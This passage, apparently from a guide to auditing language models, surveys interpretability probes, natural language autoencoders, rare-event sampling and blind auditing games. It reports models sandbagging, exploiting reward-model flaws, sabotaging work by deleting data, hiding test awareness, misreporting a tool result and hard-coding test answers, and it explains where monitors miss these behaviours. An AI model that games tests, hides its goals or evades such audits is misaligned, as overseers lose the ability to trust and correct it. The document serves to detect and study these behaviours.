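Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied how much an auditor could see. They trained small neural-network probes on four language models told to deceive. With full data and access, the probes' average AUROC was 0.99 for that type of lie, but only 0.67 for types they had not trained on, such as denying knowledge to a user with harmful intentions or deliberately choosing a wrong answer. On two of the models, the probes detected deliberate wrong answers no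 better than chance.

Access to activations reduced the number of labelled transcripts needed. A probe with 100 labelled transcripts and one layer of activations reached 0.92 on the familiar type of lie, slightly better than the 0.90 reached with 3,000 transcripts and no activations. Collecting more examples of that type did not make the probes more general. Beyond about 560 transcripts, their scores on new types fell while their scores on the familiar type kept rising.

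### What a high score can hide

Goyal and colleagues suspect that their probes partly detected the instruction to lie. A probe can always track something that merely accompanies the property. For example, a probe for failed tests might respond to the word "error". The auditor can check for this with logs where one occurs without the other, such as a log where a test called "error message" passes. The auditor can also train a classifier on the text alone. If it does as well as the probe, the activations have added little. A third check is to fit the probe to shuffled labels. A good score on unseen examples would then mean that information had leaked between the training and test sets.

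The network may also contain the information without using it for the behaviour in question. To test this, the auditor can remove the direction that the probe reads:

new h = h − ((w · h) ÷ (w · w)) × w

The probe now gives the same score for every transcript. If the summaries change more than they do after removing random directions, the model was probably using the information. If nothing changes, the model may not have used the information, or it may have another copy that this probe doesn't read. Activation patching between paired logs is an alternative that doesn't depend on w.

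To find out whether a probe works on new kinds of input, the auditor has to keep a whole kind of example out of training and then test the probe on it. Changing only the subject isn't enough. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, but the lies in all three subjects followed the same prompt template, which the probe may have learned to recognise.

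In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a task. The probe's AUROC was 0.606. A probe trained directly on sandbagging reached 0.869, so the activations did carry the information, but the first probe had learned a direction that transferred poorly.

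Yoo and Skapars then had a language model describe the 100 main directions in the role-play data, and kept the 19 whose descriptions sounded most general. A probe limited to those directions improved from 0.706 to 0.881 on a test about hiding insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars did not ablate the directions to check whether the model uses them.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the information may be in another layer, at another token, or in a form that no single direction can capture.

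### Turning activations into words

A probe can only detect the property its labels describe. Three newer kinds of tool produce words from activations, so an auditor can use them without first collecting examples of a particular property.

The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the formula as

lens(h) = softmax(U N(J h))

For Qwen3-32B, J would be a 5,120 × 5,120 table of numbers for each layer. Each number measures how much a small change in one entry of h changes one entry of the final running vector, averaged over many texts and over the current and later positions. N is the usual rescaling step, and U is the model's output table. The highest-ranked tokens are those the model is inclined to write, now or later. If a log shows a failure, the auditor might find "failed" ranked near the top just before the model writes "passed".

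*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the lens as a straight-line estimate of an activation's effect on future output. Like attribution patching, it therefore has a similar weakness where the network's response is far from a straight line. It also lists only single tokens, and the lists are informative only in a middle range of layers, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* puts at about 38 to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some positions in the text add a lot of noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) reduced this noise by sorting activations into clusters, calculating a table for each, and mostly discarding the clusters that gave poor readings.

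An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to accept another model's activations as part of its input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on tasks that included answering questions with known answers and predicting the text around an activation. In one demonstration, a model had learned to give hints about the word "tree" without ever saying it, and the oracle identified both the hinting game and the word.

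An oracle can answer correctly without having found anything hidden. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, as someone reading the transcript would. A leading question can also cause the oracle to make up a plausible answer.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being given a question about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports on autoencoders built at Anthropic from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that keep the squared difference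 between the original and rebuilt activations small. The finished autoencoders recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

That goal doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries, because some early runs without this step produced garbled text. To check for a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. The rebuilt activations became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

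Anthropic used the autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one case, which closely resembles the payroll example, Claude had to solve a sum with a calculation tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. References to deception appeared only at the misreported answer, so the researchers concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of which features affected the answer supported the first part of this explanation.

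In another case, an early version of Claude sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples. They later found some in which the request had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language.

The audit also looked for signs that Claude recognised tests without saying so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives these rates:

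| Text | Responses with signs of recognising a test |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, Claude never mentioned that it might be in a test. Nobody can directly observe whether it recognised the test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the rate at which their method found signs of recognition changed as expected. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Pushing the activations towards "this is a test" raised the rate, and pushing them away lowered it. These results support using the rates for comparisons, but a rate of 26% doesn't mean that Claude recognised exactly 26% of the tests. In a test involving blackmail, the method found fewer signs of recognition than appeared in Claude's written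 reasoning.

Individual descriptions are less reliable. They often contain false details about the text, such as a historical source it never mentions. Claims about the general theme are more accurate, as are claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. The researchers also tested whether Claude used what a description mentioned. While Claude was writing a rhyme, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

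In a harder test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in a reward model, which scores answers during training. The training produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and the agents had to find their common cause. Without access to the training data, they succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in under 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder did not help them find significantly more of the individual habits. The choice of layer also mattered, as the output from autoencoders trained at a later layer contained no references to reward models.

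A success rate of 12 to 15% is useful for generating leads, but a failed search is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. The method also takes a lot of computation. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 1,000-token transcript would take about half a million tokens. Training one for Gemma-3-27B, a model somewhat smaller than Qwen3-32B, took 16 high-end chips a day and a half, not counting the initial training on summaries.

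The other tools did badly in a test with known answers. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. With a prompt that reminded it of this role, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to a standard exam-style benchmark and 14.8% of answers to real users' messages. The researchers then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations, using ten linear probes, 22 ways of reading the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles, but none was reliably better than chance.

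All these tools were built on the original Qwen3.5-27B. Further training may have changed how the model represents a test, so tools fitted to the trained version might do better. In other ways the task was easy, since the model mostly reacted to obvious cues such as the format of an exam question.

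## Sampling parts and inputs at random

Probes and circuit searches require an auditor to know in advance which property or behaviour to investigate. An auditor who has set aside time to look for unexpected problems can instead examine randomly chosen prompts or parts of the network. Random sampling works well for estimating how common something is, but it is poor at finding rare things, and many of the flaws that auditors worry about are rare.

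### Measuring how common something is

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) used a random sample to estimate how much of a model's internal activity people can interpret. Liu and Han divided the activations with independent component analysis, which is older than the sparse autoencoder and takes less compute. It searches for directions along which the distribution of activations is as far as possible from a bell curve, such as a direction where the values are near zero on most tokens and large on a few.

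Researchers drew 50 components at random from each of three small language models. For each component, experts read the passages that activated it most strongly, proposed a label and tested the label on new prompts. For example, the component they labelled "After" scored −22.4 on "I went outside to play after I finished my homework", but only −1.0 when they changed "after" to "when". They found usable labels for 142 of the 150 components, or 94.7%.

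Another 150 components would probably give a slightly different figure. If the true share is p, about 95% of random samples of 150 will have a share within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ 150) of it. A 95% confidence interval contains every value of p that passes this test for the share actually observed:

|0.947 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ 150)

Solving for p gives an interval from about 90% to 97%.

The formula does not include the model's size, so a random sample of 150 neurons would be about as informative for Qwen3-32B, which has 1,638,400 neurons, as for a model with 10,000. A human expert in Transluce's study needed 3.6 minutes per description. At that rate, describing one sign of each sampled neuron would take nine hours. Halving the width of the interval would require about four times as many neurons.

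The interval accounts only for chance in the sampling, not for mistaken or lenient labelling. The experts had low confidence in seven of the 142 usable labels and medium confidence in eight. Counting only the 127 high-confidence labels lowers the interval to between 78% and 90%. A second expert tested those 127 with new prompts and found 121 supported and six partly supported. This supports the labels, but the second expert had seen the original labels, which makes agreement more likely. Liu and Han call the labels working hypotheses.

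The sample was also limited to components on which the algorithm had settled, and the experts labelled only the dominant sign of each. The combined figure does not show the difference between models. The experts labelled 49 of 50 components in GPT-2 Small but 45 of 50 in Qwen 3.5 2B Base, for which the interval is 79% to 96%.

### Looking for something rare

Suppose an auditor examines 3,000 random neurons in Qwen3-32B and finds nothing suspicious. If a share p of the neurons were suspicious, the chance of drawing n clean ones in a row would be about (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce such a result 5% of the time is given by

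(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, an auditor who examines 3,000 randomly chosen neurons and finds none suspicious can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of the network's neurons are suspicious. That limit is about 1,600 neurons in this network. If the auditor would recognise only half of the suspicious neurons they drew, it doubles to about 3,300 neurons.

A narrow behaviour may depend on only about 100 neurons. An auditor would need to sample about 48,000 neurons, or 3% of the model's total, to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them. Automated descriptions of that many neurons would cost only about $2,200 at Transluce's price, so the main difficulty is recognising the right neuron. An accurate description such as "dates in the 2030s" can look harmless, as in the earlier example of the 2031 malware trigger. To have the same chance of drawing all 100 neurons,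 the auditor would need to sample 99.95% of the model's neurons.

### A few connections with enormous effects

Random samples can also give misleading averages when a few parts matter far more than the rest. An extreme case is super weights, individual connections that earlier researchers had identified and whose removal ruins a model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that setting them to zero raised perplexity 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B, which has 1.28 billion connections, and from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B. Three other models collapsed in the same way.

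A random sample of a million connections from OLMo-1B would have less than a 0.1% chance of including any particular one of these. An auditor who ablated the million one at a time would probably conclude that no single connection matters much.

Choosing the largest connections is not a reliable way to find the important ones. Subramanian and colleagues removed connections chosen for their size from five other models, with no measurable effect. Those models may have no super weights, or theirs may not be among the largest connections. Unusual activations seem to be a better clue. In OLMo-1B, the same nine connections produced the largest activation spikes on all 1,000 texts tested.

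### Giving likely parts a better chance

Stratified sampling divides the parts into groups and draws from each group separately. Suppose attribution patching, applied to whichever risk the auditor ranked first, puts 80 members of a 100-neuron circuit in the top 1% of Qwen3-32B's neurons. The auditor can afford to examine 1,000 neurons and takes half from each group:

| Group | Neurons | Circuit members | Drawn | Members found on average |
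|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 16,384 | 80 | 500 | 2.4 |
| The rest | 1,622,016 | 20 | 500 | 0.006 |

The chance of finding at least one circuit member is about 92%, compared with 6% for 1,000 neurons drawn from the whole model. The auditor can also estimate the size of the circuit, because each neuron drawn from the top group represents about 33 neurons and each one drawn from the rest represents about 3,244. Finding two members in the top group and none in the rest would give an estimate of 66 neurons. However, stratified sampling does little to find circuit members that the ranking placed too low. By the rule of three, finding none in 500 draws from the rest is compatible with as many as about 9,700 members there.

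Importance sampling gives each part its own chance of selection and corrects for this afterwards by dividing each result by that chance. Suppose a layer has 1,000 connections, one with an effect of 500 and 999 with an effect of 0.5 each, so the total is 999.5. An auditor who draws ten at random and scales up will get an estimate of 500 about 99% of the time, and about 50,000 the rest of the time. Now suppose the auditor gives the large connection a one-half chance of selection on each draw, and each of the others a chance of 1 in 1,998:

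large connection: 500 ÷ (1/2) = 1,000

small connection: 0.5 ÷ (1/1,998) = 999

Any single draw now gives almost exactly the right total.

Sampling works this well only because each connection's chance of being drawn matches its effect. If the auditor had wrongly given the large connection a chance of one in a million, nearly every draw would give an estimate of about 500. The estimates would agree, so the auditor would have no sign that they were wrong.

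### Drawing prompts from real conversations

An auditor who samples prompts must first choose a population to draw them from. Random strings of tokens would be mostly gibberish, so the best source is usually a record of what people have typed.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes sampling inputs on a large scale. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has a new model write another. It then counts how often the new model misbehaves to forecast how often it will do so after release. Across several releases in the GPT-5 series, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

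In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, including its tools and the software that ran the model. Without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

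Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, and its forecast was closer for only 11 of the 20 categories. It was more useful for categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones an auditor would most want to forecast. There were 11 of these, and the simulation was closer for eight.

Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's private conversations, so OpenAI also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data, so the public data is still good enough to be useful.

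This kind of sampling cannot measure very rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

### Estimating what a test is too small to show

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study how to estimate the probability of a rare output without waiting for it to occur. They used transformers with one to four layers and inputs made of random tokens of a given kind, such as Spanish words. They measured output probabilities with 4.3 billion runs and chose tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs.

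Their most accurate methods used importance sampling. If p(x) is the normal probability of input x and q(x) is its probability under a distribution that favours the rare output, then

estimate = average of (p(x) ÷ q(x)) × (1 if x produces the output, otherwise 0)

To build q, they used gradients to find tokens that made the output more likely.

Another method extrapolated from activations by splitting each final activation into two uncorrelated pieces, then combining every first piece with every second piece. This turned 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method was less accurate, partly because uncorrelated pieces are not always independent, but it doesn't require finding an input that causes the rare output. Such an input can be practically impossible to find even when its probability is easy to estimate, for example if the network computes a cryptographic hash.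 *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also searches among activations, because text is hard to adjust in small steps. It points out that finding one failure is different from knowing how probable failures are.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) moved to commercial models and more realistic prompts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test prompt, they estimated the probability of a bad answer. This probability is often small but not zero, even when the model nearly always refuses. They then extrapolated from the ten most dangerous prompts to estimate how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set was likely to be.

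Their method writes each probability as 10^−k and assumes that k shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose k is 6 for the worst prompt in 100 and 4 for the worst in 1,000. The factor is two thirds, so the forecasts are

worst in 10,000: k ≈ 2.67, a probability of about 0.2%

worst in 100,000: k ≈ 1.78, a probability of about 1.7%

Among forecasts about misuse that used 900 prompts to predict the worst result from 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

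### The same prompt, asked thousands of times

Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one another time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always picked the most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

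To avoid needing so many samples, Angell and colleagues steered the model's activations to make harmful answers common, then corrected for this with importance sampling, which weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. If the steered model writes a harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the original does so with a probability of 1 in 10 million, the answer counts as 0.0001 of a case. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. Another model judged which answers were harmful. As with a probe's false alarms, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000 would produce ten false cases for each real one at that rate.

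Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as 10^−9 in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by training a copy of the model to produce the rare event. Unlike the steering method, theirs needs no initial examples of the event. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities below 10^−7, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting training. The largest model they tested had about 2.6 billion connections, less than a tenth as many as Qwen3-32B.

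The main danger, as with the large connection that is almost never drawn, is that the sample misses something that contributes a lot to the total. Suppose a model sometimes gives harmful instructions, in either English or Chinese, but the altered copy has learned to give them only in English. The estimate of how often the original model gives them will usually be too low, however often the copy misbehaves. Yang and colleagues limit how far the copy can drift from the original and watch for a few samples that dominate the estimate. These measures help, but they cannot reveal a kind of answer that the copy never produces.

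Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid altering the model at all. Their method is closer to stratified sampling:

1. Have the model start many answers, each with an equal weight, and pause them after a few tokens.
2. Sort the unfinished answers into groups, using the model's activations early on and a score for the harmful behaviour later.
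3. Copy answers in thinly filled groups and drop some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same.
4. Continue writing, and repeat until the answers are complete. Then add up the weights of the harmful ones.

With a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts, the best grouping needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling, while random grouping needed more than five times as many. Even with the best grouping, the estimates varied from run to run by more than their average, so an auditor should not rely on a single run.

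Auditors can reuse the answers if they later broaden their definition of harm. When Liu and colleagues broadened theirs, methods that had concentrated on the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low, while estimates from the groupings based on activations were within about 2% of the correct value.

### Mapping the safe inputs of a small network

For a small network with numerical inputs, sampling can map where the network is safe, not just estimate an overall rate. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues draw 3,500 random points from the whole range of inputs. If the outputs are all safe or all unsafe, they mark the region accordingly. Otherwise they cut the region in half and repeat the process on each half, stopping when the pieces become very small.

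The guarantee comes from the exact version of the rule of three. If n random points are all safe, then

confidence that at least a share R of the region is safe = 1 − R^n

Sampling 3,500 points per region gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of every region marked safe is in fact safe, even with 10,000 regions.

On a network with two inputs, the method took 0.4 seconds and marked 78.5% of the range as safe. An exact calculation took almost four hours and gave 79.1%. On one network from ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, the method marked 97.5% as safe in 27 seconds, while sampling a million random points gave an estimate of about 99.3%. The largest networks had 22 inputs.

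The method would not work on Qwen3-32B's prompts. Tokens have no natural order, so there is no obvious way to cut a set of prompts in half. The embedding turns a 100-token prompt into 512,000 numbers, but halving the range of each number once would create 2^512,000 regions.

### When real use differs from the test

Each of these estimates depends on an assumption about the inputs:

| Estimate | Assumption | How it can break |
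|---|---|---|
| Replayed conversations (OpenAI) | People will ask the new model what they asked the old one | A new tool attracts new kinds of request |
| Random tokens (Wu and Hilton) | Each token is independent of the others | Real sentences have grammar and context |
| Worst prompt in a larger set (Jones and colleagues) | Test prompts and real prompts come from the same population, and the trend continues | Attackers change their prompts after seeing what fails |
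| One prompt, many answers (Angell and colleagues) | The wording stays the same | An innocent rewording changes the risk by orders of magnitude |
| Safe regions (Marzari and colleagues) | Inputs are spread evenly over each region | Real inputs cluster in the unsafe 0.5% |

Even a modest change in the mix of inputs can greatly change a model's overall failure rate. Suppose a model fails on one English request in 100,000 and one Korean request in 100. If 1% of requests are in Korean, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 9,100. If the company launches the model in Seoul and the Korean share rises to 20%, the rate becomes about 1 in 500, although the model hasn't changed. An auditor who reported the rate for each language could quickly recalculate the overall rate without testing the model again.

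Attackers are a harder case because they can send the same successful prompt every time. A model with a secret trigger phrase may never fail in ordinary conversations but fail every time for someone who knows the phrase. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every possible real input some chance of being sampled. For Qwen3-32B, however, the probability of a particular five-token phrase appearing at a given position in random text is about 10^−26, far lower than the 10^−9 or so of the rarest events in these experiments.

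## Testing audit methods on models with planted problems

If an auditor searches Qwen3-32B for a secret trigger and finds nothing, either the model has no trigger or the search missed it. A blind test, in which one team trains a known flaw into a model and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is, helps to tell which. Blind tests are the main direct evidence on whether a method of choosing where to look works, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's natural flaws to check an audit against.

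### A hidden objective and four teams

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an exercise that several later tests reuse. They gave four teams the model described earlier, which has dozens of odd habits, and asked them to find its hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model learned about these flaws from invented documents in its training text. The documents described an Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases without revealing why.

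Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams succeeded. Szablewski and colleagues note that one of the techniques that worked was inspecting the active features of a sparse autoencoder. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes at this task depended crucially on access to the training data. Somebody who has only downloaded the weights of Qwen3-32B cannot search the training data for "reward model", as the developer can.

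The exercise also included no clean models, so it didn't test whether the teams would wrongly accuse one.

### Adding clean models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included clean models. Auditors received five models and had to say which were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. Two of the models were sandbagging, and some of the five had odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages while reasoning.

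In the first phase, three or four auditors had a total of 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, change prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three clean models, and confidently judged only one model fit for release, which was sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

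Coin tosses for each model would do as badly as the first result about 19% of the time, so the score is weak evidence that the auditors were worse than chance. Their mistakes are more informative. They relied mostly on transcripts, in which the harmless habits looked suspicious. Linear probes for deception would have led to somewhat better predictions, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

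The most useful method was to fine-tune a model on a single correct answer from the test. This restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the clean models too, so improvement alone does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

### AI agents as auditors

People can take a blind test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They also differ in skill, and there are too few experts for large experiments. AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three:

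- An investigator with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for training data solved the hidden-objective exercise in 13% of attempts. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%.
- An evaluation agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had named. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.
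- A red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

Single investigators tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, which is probably why fresh starts helped so much. If each attempt has a 13% chance of success, at least one of four independent attempts would succeed about 43% of the time, although somebody would still have to recognise the right answer. Anthropic developed and tested the investigator on the same exercise, so both success rates may be too high.

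Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders on this exercise, using agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and also found that letting the agents search more of the training data could make the audit worse. The invented documents were in the pretraining text, and agents that could search only this text often found them almost immediately. Agents that could also search data from later stages did worse, because they assumed that the misbehaviour came from later training and mostly searched there. An auditor with access to all the data should therefore set aside some searches for each stage.

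The text used to train a sparse autoencoder also matters. In Anthropic's earlier experiments, agents succeeded when the autoencoder's training text included the invented documents and failed when it didn't. An auditor who downloads a ready-made autoencoder gets one trained without such documents.

In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). Three of their five models sabotaged Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and had not been trained to hide it. An agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher then had two hours to judge the five models and classified them all correctly.

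The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and almost always noted it when describing individual transcripts, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid this evidence. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour. Auditors who use agents should also read the highest-scoring transcripts themselves rather than rely on the agents' summaries.

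### AuditBench

Tests on one or five models can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All then had either weaker or stronger training not to admit the behaviour, making four models for each behaviour.

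The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It can always chat with the model under audit and change that model's instructions, and it usually has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and another language model decides whether any of them describes the hidden behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 11,648 audits.

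| Tool added to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
| Three unusual ways of prompting, which the agent operates itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Choosing the first words of the answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
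| Having the model continue plain text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |

The last three rows use the same ways of prompting as the row above them, but a second language model writes many varied prompts and gives the agent all the results. None of these tools needs access to activations, although a company's ordinary chat service may not allow them.

The best tool, continuing plain text, worked much better on some models than on others. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models that had learned from documents. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the models that had learned from conversations.

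The results for white-box tools, averaged over five of them, also depended on the training:

| Source of the behaviour | Training not to admit it | Effect of adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Changed by less than one percentage point |
| Documents | Stronger | Fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Fell by 3.8 points |

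Each row covers only 14 models, so a gain of 6.7 points could easily be larger or smaller with other behaviours. In the last row, which is the hardest group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 did worse.

Some tools had a much larger effect on individual models than their averages show. One model criticised proposals to regulate AI, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent identify this. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The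 agent followed up on this and succeeded in 14 of 16 runs.

These success rates measure how often the hidden behaviour was among ten guesses. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the rates don't show how often an auditor with the same tools would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

### The gap between tools and agents

A tool can produce good evidence without making the agent more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by applying each tool to each model and having a language model judge whether the output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, and the paper gives three reasons for this.

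Agents don't use the tools enough. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue plain text, the agent never tried this. When the agent operated the tool itself, it succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the version with generated prompts found reliably.

Noisy tools also distract agents from better approaches. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time investigating these. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of those agents used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

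The third problem is turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not check for this kind of cheating. They made similar mistakes with plain text. Petri's summaries described one model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agents mistook this for sycophancy.

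A tool's score in isolation is therefore a poor guide to its value in an audit. The tool needs to be tested with the person or agent who will use it. Sheshadri and colleagues also had to filter the output of their sparse autoencoder and activation oracles in several stages before an agent could use it.

### Where to start looking

These results support starting with a broad search of the model's behaviour, using many generated prompts, when an auditor of Qwen3-32B has no particular suspicion. Chat alone was enough to detect flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, because the models did these things in ordinary conversations. Combining different searches helps to detect less obvious behaviours. With Petri's transcripts, the agent noticed that a model deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it noticed excessive concern for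 animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone.

Internal tools are worth trying when the broad search has stalled, because they may suggest a subject to ask about. In the AI regulation example, the features suggested the subject, and the agent then confirmed the behaviour with ordinary questions. Internal tools are also worth trying when the outputs may be misleading. The sandbagging models' wrong answers looked like a weaker model's genuine mistakes, so reading more of them would probably not have helped.

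The auditor of the payroll agent can skip this search and start with the competing explanations, because the company already knows that the agent writes false summaries.

### Natural behaviours and stronger agents

AuditBench used a small model as its agent and artificial flaws in the models it audited, and either could explain why the white-box tools did badly. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used stronger agents and behaviours that nobody had planted. Claude looked for surprising answers to prompts, mostly from real users, and then edited the prompts to find the cause.

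In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function with two parameters called "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the error.

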